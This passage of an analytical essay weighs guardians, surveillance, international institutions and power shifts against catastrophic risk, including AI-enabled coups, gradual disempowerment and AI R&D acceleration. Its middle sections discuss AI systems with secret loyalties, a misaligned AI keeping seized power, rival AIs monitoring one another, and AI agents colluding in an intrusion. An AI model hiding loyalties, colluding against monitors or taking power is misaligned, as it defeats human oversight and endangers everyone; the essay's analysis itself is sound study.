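| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | A state that strikes first with nuclear weapons escapes almost unharmed |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing a little damage | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 15 or 20°C |
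| 0 | People overlook a hidden danger and cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

Type 0 is the hardest for any political arrangement to prevent, because even well-coordinated people would go ahead if they didn't know of the danger. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Scientists working under a world government might have made the same mistake.

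For the other types, Bostrom thinks that improving everyone's motives instead of adding police would achieve little. If a Type 1 technology is destructive enough, a single malicious user could cause disaster, so he guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. For Type 2b, suppose half the population would do something harmful to save 1 per cent of their income. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only if the actual saving happened to lie between 1 and 2 per cent.

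### Watching everyone

Bostrom concludes that a general defence needs much stronger preventive policing within states and much stronger global governance. His example of such policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI systems analyse the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of global output.

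Policing would help mainly with Type 1. It would not stop states from attacking each other, and might make such attacks worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their own people. Types 2a and 2b therefore require an authority that can make states comply. Some dangers require both policing and such an authority. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

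If states wait until the danger appears to build a surveillance system, they might be too late. The system would take years to build, while a blog post explaining how to misuse a biology paper could appear only days after the paper. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would also make tyranny easier, since a future government would only have to switch the system on. As a safeguard, the system could require several independent parties to agree before it revealed anything. Bostrom does not decide whether such a system would be worth having on balance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and points to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

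A world that fully adopted both remedies might have what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence could each be a singleton. Any of them could stop arms races and solve other problems that independent states might never solve.

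People would also lose some of their current protections under a singleton. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can emigrate, rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that do better. Nobody could do any of this under a bad singleton, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

### Two ways to reach 63 per cent

Bostrom notes that when many actors can each do something independently, the chance that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose 1,000 laboratories could each release a germ that would destroy civilisation, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 63 per cent.

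Suppose a guardian prevents all such catastrophes but has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning permanently abusive. The chance that it avoids this for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the chance that it turns abusive in that time is also about 63 per cent.

The answers match because the expected number of disasters is one in both cases (1,000 × 0.001 and 100 × 0.01). But the laboratories reach 63 per cent in one year and the guardian takes a hundred. With those laboratories, a catastrophe within ten years would be almost certain. To be as safe as the guardian, each laboratory would need a yearly risk of about one in 100,000. When the probabilities are small, *N* independent actors with a yearly risk *p* are safer than a guardian with a yearly risk *g* if

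*N* × *p* < *g*.

Rules can lower both *N* and *p*. If a licensing system closed all but 100 of the laboratories, and inspections cut the annual risk at each to 0.01 per cent, the combined risk would be about 1 per cent a year, the same as the guardian's. This would not require watching the whole population, provided the germ was hard to make outside a laboratory. Licensing would be useless against Bostrom's bomb made from household materials, because *N* would be in the billions.

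The laboratory figure assumes that the risks are independent and equal. If all 1,000 laboratories could only fail together, for example because they share faulty equipment, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 0.1 per cent instead of 63 per cent. If ten laboratories each had a 10 per cent risk and the rest had none, the average risk per laboratory would be unchanged and the overall chance would be 65 per cent, but inspectors who found those ten could remove all the danger. The calculation also assumes that nobody can contain a germ after its release.

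The 63 per cent figure for the guardian applies only if its protection is perfect and abuse can never be undone. If the guardian stopped only 99 per cent of the laboratories' accidents and attacks, the chance of either a catastrophe or an abusive guardian within a century would be about 87 per cent. If protection were perfect but people could reverse half of all abuses, the figure would fall to 39 per cent, which is a reason to ask Popper's question even about a guardian.

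Finally, the calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. That may be reasonable for a human government, since any new leader might be a tyrant. But a machine whose aims never changed might carry nearly all its risk at the start. If it had a 20 per cent chance of starting with the wrong aims and no chance of going wrong later, it would be riskier than the human guardian over the first two decades but safer over a century. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the calculations can show which facts matter but not which arrangement is safer.

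### When the leading state declines

Bostrom observes that one dominant superpower could in theory supply the missing global governance if it could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether cooperation needs such a state. The economist Charles Kindleberger, in *The World in Depression* (1973), blamed the depth and length of the Great Depression partly on the lack of a leading country that would keep its markets open to goods others could not sell, keep lending abroad, and provide cash during banking panics. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was not yet willing to.

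A simple example shows why size might matter. Suppose keeping the world economy stable costs 10 and brings benefits of 30, which countries share in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with half the world economy gets 15, so it gains even if it pays the whole cost. If its share falls to 30 per cent, it gets only 9 and stops paying, even though this leaves the world as a whole worse off.

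Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a dominant state makes rules that suit itself, but other states eventually grow faster and the cost of leading rises. In the past, a great war has usually decided who makes the next set of rules. On this view, called hegemonic stability theory, a guardian can keep order only while it remains dominant.

Robert Keohane, who named the theory, agreed that American dominance had helped to create the rules of the post-war economy, but argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation could continue as that dominance faded. In the example, a country with 30 per cent of the economy and another with 20 per cent together get 15, so they could share the cost of 10 and both gain. But each has to know that the other is paying. International institutions provide that information, make a reputation for cheating damaging, and save governments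 from negotiating everything afresh. They are also easier to maintain than to create, so states may keep rules that they could not have agreed on from scratch.

Keohane's study of oil gave mixed results. Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974 to help one another in a shortage. When the revolution in Iran disrupted supplies in 1979, they competed for oil and helped push up the price. After Iraq and Iran went to war in 1980, the agency encouraged its members to use their stocks instead of buying oil, and Keohane thought this did some good.

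John Mearsheimer replied in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power. Great powers set them up for their own purposes and ignore them when those purposes change. States may also refuse a deal that benefits both sides, because a partner that gains more could later become a threat. Mearsheimer credited the long peace in Cold War Europe to the balance between two superpowers rather than to NATO. Keohane and Lisa Martin answered that if institutions had so little effect, it would be hard to explain why governments put so much effort into them.

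Trade provides better evidence for Keohane than security does. A 1979 agreement cut industrial tariffs by about a third, when the American share of the world economy was already well below its post-war peak. But most of the countries that kept cooperating were allies that still relied on the United States for defence, so they still had a guardian, though a weaker one. Governments also have time to retaliate when another breaks a trade rule, but they may not have time if a state can win a war by striking first.

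### A machine as guardian

A friendly superintelligence would avoid some weaknesses of human guardians. It would not die and leave its power to a worse successor, or have to buy the loyalty of generals. Bostrom suggests that people might hardly notice it in their daily lives, because it could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave the rest to them.

The generals, however, are a safeguard as well as a weakness. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups around the world between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed. Plotters have needed soldiers and officials to help them, or at least not to stand in their way. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. They describe three ways it might happen:

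- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which could then pass them on to the later systems that they help to build, including military ones.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Any of these could turn a project to build a guardian for everyone into one that serves its owners. Outsiders might be unable for years to tell an AI loyal to humanity from one secretly loyal to a single executive. So describing a machine guardian as "aligned" is incomplete without specifying whom it is aligned with.

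The two dangers can also add to each other. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that someone who seizes power with AI would have to trust the AI completely, because few humans would be left to control it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. On this view, a human coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over, and may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

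Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose defences close to Madison's. They want developers to make AI systems refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check them for hidden loyalties, and several separate bodies to have access to the most powerful systems. These measures would have to be in place early, since a group that already had an obedient AI army could ignore them.

### Machines that watch one another

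The science-fiction writer David Brin would rely on rivalry among AIs. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he argues that the only way anyone has ever restrained powerful people is by making them compete under rules, in arenas such as courts, markets, science and elections. There, lawyers and companies expose their rivals. He thinks humans will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats, so he wants other AIs to do it.

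For this to work, each AI has to be an identifiable individual. Brin objects to a few companies or governments owning all the AIs, which he likens to feudalism, and to AIs copying themselves everywhere, which he sees as chaos. He also rejects a single supreme machine as a despot. He proposes that each advanced AI should have a registered identity, tied to a specific piece of computer hardware that anyone can check. Customers and other AIs would refuse to deal with any AI that lacked this identity. AIs that reported wrongdoing would earn more memory or processing power, and weaker AIs would need a stronger one to vouch for them.

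Brin (2023) agreed in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* that rivalry among AIs would still need law, just as competitive games need rules and referees. He also wanted incentives to keep the top AIs separate, since AIs under one company's control cannot be rivals. Madison made a similar point about judges, who would not be truly independent if the legislature controlled their pay. Brin repeated his case in Imagining the Digital Future's *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026), where he was sceptical of teaching machines ethical values when their training data contain so many examples of people ignoring them.

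Independence matters as much here as it does for the laboratories, but with the opposite effect. Suppose ten AIs watch an eleventh, and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a plot. If their chances are independent, all ten miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.5¹⁰). If they are copies with the same blind spot, they all miss it half the time. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin therefore calls for a diversity of types, designs and minds. But AIs different enough to catch each other may also have more varied aims, possibly including a terrible one.

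Rival AIs might also conspire instead of informing on each other, as the OpenAI agents did when they worked together on the Hugging Face intrusion. Brin's rewards for informing would have to be worth more than a share of what the conspirators could take. His scheme also needs AIs of roughly equal strength, because reporting an AI achieves nothing if it is stronger than all the others combined. Brin says he doesn't know whether the scheme would work, but he thinks nothing else could.

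Exposing fraud or propaganda after the event is enough, because a court can punish the offender and repair some of the damage. But a germ that kills billions has to be stopped before it is released. Rival AIs would have to detect preparations in people's homes and laboratories, and someone would have to act on their reports at once. This would require much of the surveillance Bostrom describes, though several competing AIs could do the watching instead of a single guardian.

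### Is a guardian an institution?

Hobbes called a state that people create by agreement a commonwealth "by institution". He also held that agreements are only words without a sword to enforce them. Later readers have often noticed that the agreement that creates the sovereign must then be only words too. The sovereign's power to enforce agreements depends on soldiers, each of whom obeys partly because the others do.

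The philosopher Jean Hampton argued in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) that Hobbes's people need only settle on the same leader, without a binding contract. Once most of them expect the others to obey someone, it is in each person's interest to obey too. Naunihal Singh found something similar when he interviewed people who took part in coups in Ghana. Officers mostly tried to join whichever side they expected to win, and plotters seized radio stations to make their victory seem certain. If this is right, a human guardian is itself an institution, because its power depends on a shared rule about whom to obey. That power can vanish when people stop expecting each other to follow the rule.

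A superintelligence that ran its own factories and weapons would not depend on anyone's obedience, so its power would come purely from capability, even if it enforced excellent rules. While building it, people would need institutions to decide whose aims it should serve, but it could outlast all of those institutions.

Bostrom's idea of a singleton covers both kinds and also allows for one with no ruler. He suggests that a moral code could spread until it became self-enforcing, if its followers favoured one another. With enough followers and good enough monitoring, everyone else would gain by joining. Such a code would be an institution in the same sense as the buyers' boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model, but it would cover the whole world.

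An institutional guardian can have rules for replacing the people who run it. Hobbes feared that any such rule would bring back war because nobody could judge when it applied, but a fixed election date removes much of that uncertainty. In a world with a black ball, even a short gap in protection might be fatal, so a world republic would have to change its rulers without interrupting its defences. Democracies already do this on a small scale, since voters can replace everyone who gives the police their orders while the police stay at work.

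## Do institutions survive a large shift in power?

The losers of an election usually accept the result because they expect another chance in a few years. A side that expects to become permanently weaker has less reason to wait. If it can win a fight now but not later, it may attack even though peace would leave more to share.

War is wasteful, so both sides can gain by agreeing on a peaceful division instead, as in Salib and Goldstein's example. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. He found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have a motive to misrepresent what they know about their own strength, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

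### Promises that the stronger side will break

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell worked out when a shift in power is large and fast enough to make a lasting settlement impossible. For example, suppose two sides have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another tomorrow. A war destroys 10 per cent of every remaining prize, and the winner keeps the rest. The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.8, but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.2.

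The declining side can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 from fighting now. To keep the peace, the rising side can give up all of today's prize, which is worth 1. But the rising side could get 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 by fighting tomorrow, so it will not settle for less then, which leaves at most 0.28 for the declining side. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to the declining side, so it attacks. If the rising side can dictate tomorrow's terms, it will offer only the 0.18 that the declining side could expect from a war then, and peace is worth 1.18.

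| Declining side's chance of winning tomorrow | Value of fighting today | Best possible peace | Peace if the rising side dictates tomorrow's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.44 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.64 | 1.54 |

If the chance falls only to 0.6, peace is better than war on any terms. At 0.4, it depends on how tomorrow's bargaining goes.

In the first row, a deal that gave the declining side 1.5 and the rising side 0.5 would be better for both than war, which gives them 1.44 and 0.36. But the rising side would have to accept 0.5 tomorrow, when it could fight for 0.72 instead, so it might break even a promise it made sincerely today.

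Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with what a war would waste. Let *M*ᴿ and *M*ᴰ be what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting, *B* the value of everything there is to divide from now on, and δ the discount factor. Peace must break down if

δ*M*ᴿ(tomorrow) − *M*ᴿ(today) > *B* − [*M*ᴿ(today) + *M*ᴰ(today)].

The example has no discounting, so δ is 1. The left side of the inequality is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 and the right side is 2 − (0.36 + 1.44) = 0.2. The left side is larger, so the rising and declining sides fight. If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.6, the left side is zero, because the rising side is stronger tomorrow but has only one prize left to win.

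Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. If the sides share prizes indefinitely and are very patient, a war that destroys a fraction *d* of everything becomes certain once a single step changes either side's chance of winning by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). When *d* is 10 per cent, the limit is about 11 percentage points. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 in one step far exceeds it, but six steps of 10 points each stay below it, and the two sides can adjust their agreement after each one. The limit is higher when war is more destructive, at about 43 points if war would destroy 30 per cent.

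The same thing can happen when neither side is growing. If striking first gives a big advantage, a state that waits hands that advantage to its rival. A state may also refuse to give up land that would make its rival stronger in the next dispute. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967.

Everyone in Powell's model is rational and knows exactly how strong everyone else is, so greater intelligence would not by itself prevent the war. Institutions might prevent it if they transfer power rather than just make promises. Powell's condition also applies to Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of how countries become democratic. An elite facing a revolt can promise to share its wealth, but people know it may take everything back once they have gone home. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they keep some power after the revolt is over, but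 the elite has to make this reform while the threat of revolt still gives it a reason to.

Real leaders do not always follow this logic. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union for ever would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship, and wondered whether there might be a duty to start the war at the best moment, but he didn't start one. The United States also overtook Britain as the largest economy in the late nineteenth century without a war between them, though the change took decades. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", but advanced AI might produce one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to build superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk that rivals would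 attack before it finished.

### Qing China and its stronger visitors

Qing China had kept order at home for a long time before it met a much stronger outsider. In the eighteenth century most of its people lived in peace, public granaries relieved famines, and the population roughly doubled to more than 300 million. Britain went to war with China in 1839, after a Qing official in Canton destroyed British merchants' opium. The Qing army had about 800,000 soldiers on paper, but they were scattered across the empire, and steamships could tow British guns up the rivers faster than troops could march to meet them. In 1842 the Qing gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade.

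China's earlier defeats contributed to its later ones. When Japan beat China in 1895, it took Taiwan and an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver, more than two years' revenue for the Qing government. Japan spent most of the money on its armed forces. By 1898 Germany, Russia, Britain and France were all demanding naval bases on the Chinese coast.

One can read this as a failure of rigid institutions. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor froze the number of people liable for the head tax, and his successors kept treating low taxes as a mark of good government, so the state had little to spend on ships. It chose its officials by examinations on the Confucian classics until 1905. It had several regional fleets instead of one navy, and the southern fleets mostly stayed out of the war with Japan. When the Guangxu emperor ordered sweeping reforms in 1898, the Empress Dowager Cixi stopped them after about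 a hundred days. Japan had faced similar pressure since American warships arrived in 1853. Within about five years of taking power in 1868, its new rulers had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and reformed the land tax.

The other reading is that good order at home does not protect a country against stronger outsiders. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as well off as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain pulled ahead partly because it had conveniently located coal and access to American land. On this view, Chinese institutions worked well until China faced an opponent they could not restrain. Britain's own institutions could have restrained it, and nearly did in April 1840, when the government survived a vote of censure over the war with China by 271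 votes to 262.

The second reading seems better for 1839, because no plausible tax reform would have given the Qing a steam fleet in time. The first is stronger for the next half-century, when Japan showed how much a threatened state could change, though Japan was smaller and had China's defeat as a warning. The two readings also share a cause. The economic historian Tuan-Hwee Sng has argued that the rulers of such a huge empire could not watch their officials closely, so they kept taxes low to prevent the officials' extortion from provoking revolts. Low taxes helped to keep the peace at home but left the empire weak abroad. Japan's old institutions didn't survive either, and the country stayed independent because its leaders got rid of them.

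### When a state no longer needs its people

Institutions can also weaken without an attack or a broken treaty. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people to function. People exert visible control through elections and consumer choice, and less visible control because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, while companies need workers and customers. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens for money and military service.

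If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, each of these ties loosens:

- Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that let AI decide faster. In the United States about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. As that share falls, people also matter less as customers.
- Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies' profits and less from wages, so they lose less if they neglect education or ignore voters.
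- Automated police and armies do not refuse orders or join a revolt.
- Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complicated for people to challenge without the help of another AI.

All of this could happen without any machine planning it, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Aligning individual AI systems would therefore not be enough. In terms of the earlier threshold for restraining the strongest agent, people would have less and less power to contribute to the common defence, even if no agent had set out to overpower them.

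Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that a healthy institution can easily rescue a failing one. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but it leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The companies can also use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide much. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food, because machines make more profitable use of those resources.

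### Evidence from oil states

Governments that live off oil may already show what happens to institutions when rulers depend less on their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* points to "rentier states", whose income comes largely from selling resources abroad. Their rulers don't need to tax most citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If that makes them less accountable, a government that lives off AI might become less accountable too.

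The evidence for this political form of the resource curse is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But oil states differ from others in many ways, and some were autocracies before anyone found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic, and if anything made them less so.

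Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that oil became an obstacle to democracy after that. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the money, and a government that only hosts AI companies would be in a different position from one that owns them.

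An experiment by Laura Paler in Indonesia tests the proposed mechanism more directly. Paler led some people to think of their local government's money as taxes they had paid, and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group did more to monitor the government and to act against leaders they disapproved of. This supports the idea that people watch their own money more closely, but it gives little evidence about whether a government would stop listening to people if it no longer needed their taxes.

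Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that oil wealth weakens democracy. It had been a democracy for decades when drillers found the Ekofisk oil field in 1969, and it remains one. Strong institutions seem able to survive a large influx of oil money, at least if they are in place beforehand. However, Norwegians still pay high taxes and most of them still work, so their government has never stopped depending on them.

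The comparison with oil states may overstate the risk to old democracies, because many oil states never had strong controls on their rulers to lose. But AI may pose a greater risk than oil does, because it could replace soldiers, while oil money can only pay them. The Gulf monarchies share much of their wealth with their citizens partly because an uprising is still possible.

### Would people let it happen?

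Critics of the gradual story can point to retired people, whom governments treat well although they no longer work or serve in the army. Pensioners vote in large numbers and politicians fear losing their votes, so a formal right can protect people who have stopped being useful. This is a good argument against the view that usefulness is the only protection, but it is weaker as a forecast. Like Hanson's comparison with retirees, it is limited by the fact that the people in charge of an automated state need not expect to become ordinary citizens.

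People could also keep much of their economic power after losing their wages if most of them owned AI systems, through shares or a public fund, and those systems did what their owners wanted. They could ask the systems to warn them when a policy would leave them worse off. Kulveit and colleagues assume that competitive pressure would overwhelm such efforts, but competition operates under rules about property, tax and voting that people can still change. Their argument holds only if people fail to change those rules for a long time while they still have the votes to do so. That could happen if the benefits of AI arrived early and the loss of influence was hard to see.

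*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts in which people lose power gradually assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption. Mass unemployment could produce strikes, bans or a change of government long before people became powerless. Such a reaction is more likely if the change takes decades and many people lose their jobs at once. If the change takes five years, automated police may be in place before an opposition has organised.

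### How fast is power shifting now?

The best recent evidence on speed comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up.

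The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

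Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall rate of progress would be remarkable. Progress comes partly from more computing power, so better algorithms would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If it matters as much as their labour, output grows with the square root of labour, and they would need to do four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²). Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra roughly guesses that a doubling today would require ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated about twelve times.

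The process could feed on itself, since better models would speed up the work on their successors. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. After reading the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed things down. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same for some time. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

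Faster research does not necessarily shift power faster. If every developer sped up equally, their ranking would stay the same, but each month of lead would represent more progress. If they all doubled their pace, a six-month lead would equal a year's lead at the old rate. Turning a better model into military or industrial power also requires building factories, which takes time even with excellent advice. METR measured one company's progress on a certain kind of task, but nobody has a comparable measure of the power that comes from it.

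In Powell's model, a single step is roughly the time the parties need to strike a new bargain. If governments take two years to renegotiate a treaty, the relevant shift is the change in the odds over those two years. Faster AI progress could push that shift over the limit even if each month's change looked small. Secrecy adds Fearon's other cause of war, because rivals who cannot see how far ahead a company or country is may overestimate its lead and act on the mistake. An outside assessment can correct them, but gaps in its evidence limit how much.

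### Can institutions improve in time?

Many people who put alignment first accept that better institutions would make the world safer but doubt that anyone can build them quickly enough. Large reforms often take a decade or more. If only two or three years separate AI that could greatly help governments from AI that could overpower them, most reforms will arrive too late. Some add that only these few years matter, because much more capable AI, if aligned, will solve most of today's coordination problems anyway. Powell's model is a reason to doubt that claim, since even perfectly informed, rational parties fight in it. Very capable AI might find new ways to make promises binding, but someone would have to adopt them before the shift in power made doing so unattractive.

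Crises can greatly speed up reform. Franklin Roosevelt became US president on 4 March 1933, in the middle of a banking panic. He closed the banks two days later, and on 9 March Congress passed an emergency law to reopen the sound ones under supervision. By June it had created federal deposit insurance. About 4,000 banks failed in 1933, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934. International agreements can also come quickly. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals responsible, in September 1987.

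Both reforms followed years of preparation. Members of Congress had made 150 proposals for insuring or guaranteeing deposits since 1886, and chemists had warned about the ozone layer in 1974. So a crisis may let a society quickly adopt what people have spent years working out, which is a reason to prepare plans before any government wants them.

Crises speed up bad changes as well. The day after a fire at the German parliament in February 1933, Hitler's government issued a decree suspending freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The decree stayed in force until 1945. And a crisis is useful only if enough people survive it with the power to respond.

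AI could shorten some of the work by drafting rules, checking compliance and helping negotiators find common ground. In experiments that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, small groups of British participants discussed divisive political questions. They preferred an AI's summary of their shared position to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The result was modest, and the participants had little to lose by agreeing. Companies and armies trying to escape the rules would also have these tools.

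Some steps in a reform are hard to speed up. Suppose a reform takes six years, with four for drafting, negotiation and training inspectors, and two for elections and for people to see that the rules apply to everyone. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the whole reform would still take 2.4 years. If faster AI progress also cut the time before the danger arrived from four years to two, the reform would finish too late even with AI's help.

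People's trust in a rule tends to build slowly, because it depends on what they have seen others do. Reforms that rely on existing habits therefore have a better chance than those that need new ones. Roosevelt could reopen the banks within days because Americans already used them, and because most believed him when he said on the radio that their money was safe. People queued to redeposit their money when the banks reopened.

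## Did institutions or wealth save more lives in disasters and pandemics?

Earthquakes and storms strike rich and poor countries, both well and badly governed, so researchers can compare their death tolls. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn 2005) compares 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths, which fits Wildavsky's claim that wealth brings safety. Kahn estimates that disasters killed 9.4 people per million a year in a country with an income of about $2,000 a head, and 1.8 per million in one with about $14,000. In a country of 100 million people, that is a difference of 760 deaths a year. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

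The effects of wealth and institutions are hard to tell apart because rich countries are usually well governed. When two explanatory variables have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each estimated effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*²). If the correlation between income and the quality of government were 0.8, for example, the variance would be about 2.8 times as large, and data from 73 countries would give estimates about as precise as data from 26 countries would if the two were unrelated.

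### Comparing a country with itself

Ferreira (2011), in *Nature, Socioeconomics and Flood Mortality*, ran a stricter test on 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008. Comparisons across countries gave results like Kahn's. Among floods of the same size, a 10 per cent higher income was associated with about 4 per cent fewer deaths, and one point less corruption on a scale from 0 to 6 with about a fifth fewer. Both associations disappeared when Ferreira compared each country only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of lasting features such as geography.

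Something else about rich countries with little corruption may save lives. But the test may also have missed a real effect, because a country's level of corruption seldom changes much in two decades. Tol (2021) had the same problem in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*. When Tol compared each country with itself over time, only income and the severity of the event still mattered, but the measures of government had varied too little to show an effect.

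Income also held up better than other factors when researchers rechecked a well-known 2007 study by Hideki Toya and Mark Skidmore. The study had reported that higher income, education, open trade and a developed financial system all reduce disaster deaths. *Replication Study* reproduced its figures exactly, then updated the data and corrected for the few disasters with enormous death tolls. The effect of income became substantially larger, and there was no longer any evidence that the other factors, including the size of government, mattered.

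These comparisons leave out protection that works before a flood starts. Ferreira found that countries had smaller floods as they grew richer, presumably because they could afford dams and levees. Less corrupt countries had slightly larger floods, perhaps because some governments deliberately let rivers spread over empty land. After the Mississippi flooded in 1993, for example, more than 25,000 homes were moved off its floodplain. Tol found that extreme events in countries with larger tax revenues were less likely to hurt anyone, but did more harm when they did. These countries may prevent the small disasters, so only the worst appear in the statistics.

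### The case for institutions

Better measurements of the hazard have strengthened the case for institutions. Tennant and Gilmore (2020), in *Government effectiveness and institutions as determinants of tropical cyclone mortality*, mapped where the strongest winds blew in more than 1,000 cyclone disasters between 1979 and 2016. Their sample covered 67 countries, according to *Hurricanes and Health Equity*. Among countries with the same average income, those with more effective governments had fewer deaths. Within countries, more people died when the strongest winds hit areas with high infant mortality. Tennant and Gilmore treat infant mortality as a sign of poor public services, but it is also a sign of poverty.

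Corruption seems to matter too. Cevik and Jalles (2023) studied 135 countries between 1980 and 2020 and found that more corrupt ones lost a larger share of their people to disasters, after adjusting for economic conditions and health care. In earthquakes, this may be because builders who bribe inspectors can save money on steel and concrete. Ambraseys and Bilham (2011) calculated that 83 per cent of deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes over the previous 30 years were in countries more corrupt than their incomes would predict.

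*Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) uses a model fitted to floods from 2000 to 2014 to predict deaths in floods from 2015 to 2018. With each country's actual politics, the model predicted an average of 93 deaths per flood. With New Zealand's level of democracy, institutional quality and peace in every country, and incomes unchanged, it predicted 48. Changing one political measure at a time lowered the predicted deaths by 4 to 48 per cent, with wide margins of error. Vesco and colleagues also report that, unlike in Ferreira's study, politics still mattered when they compared each country with itself over time.

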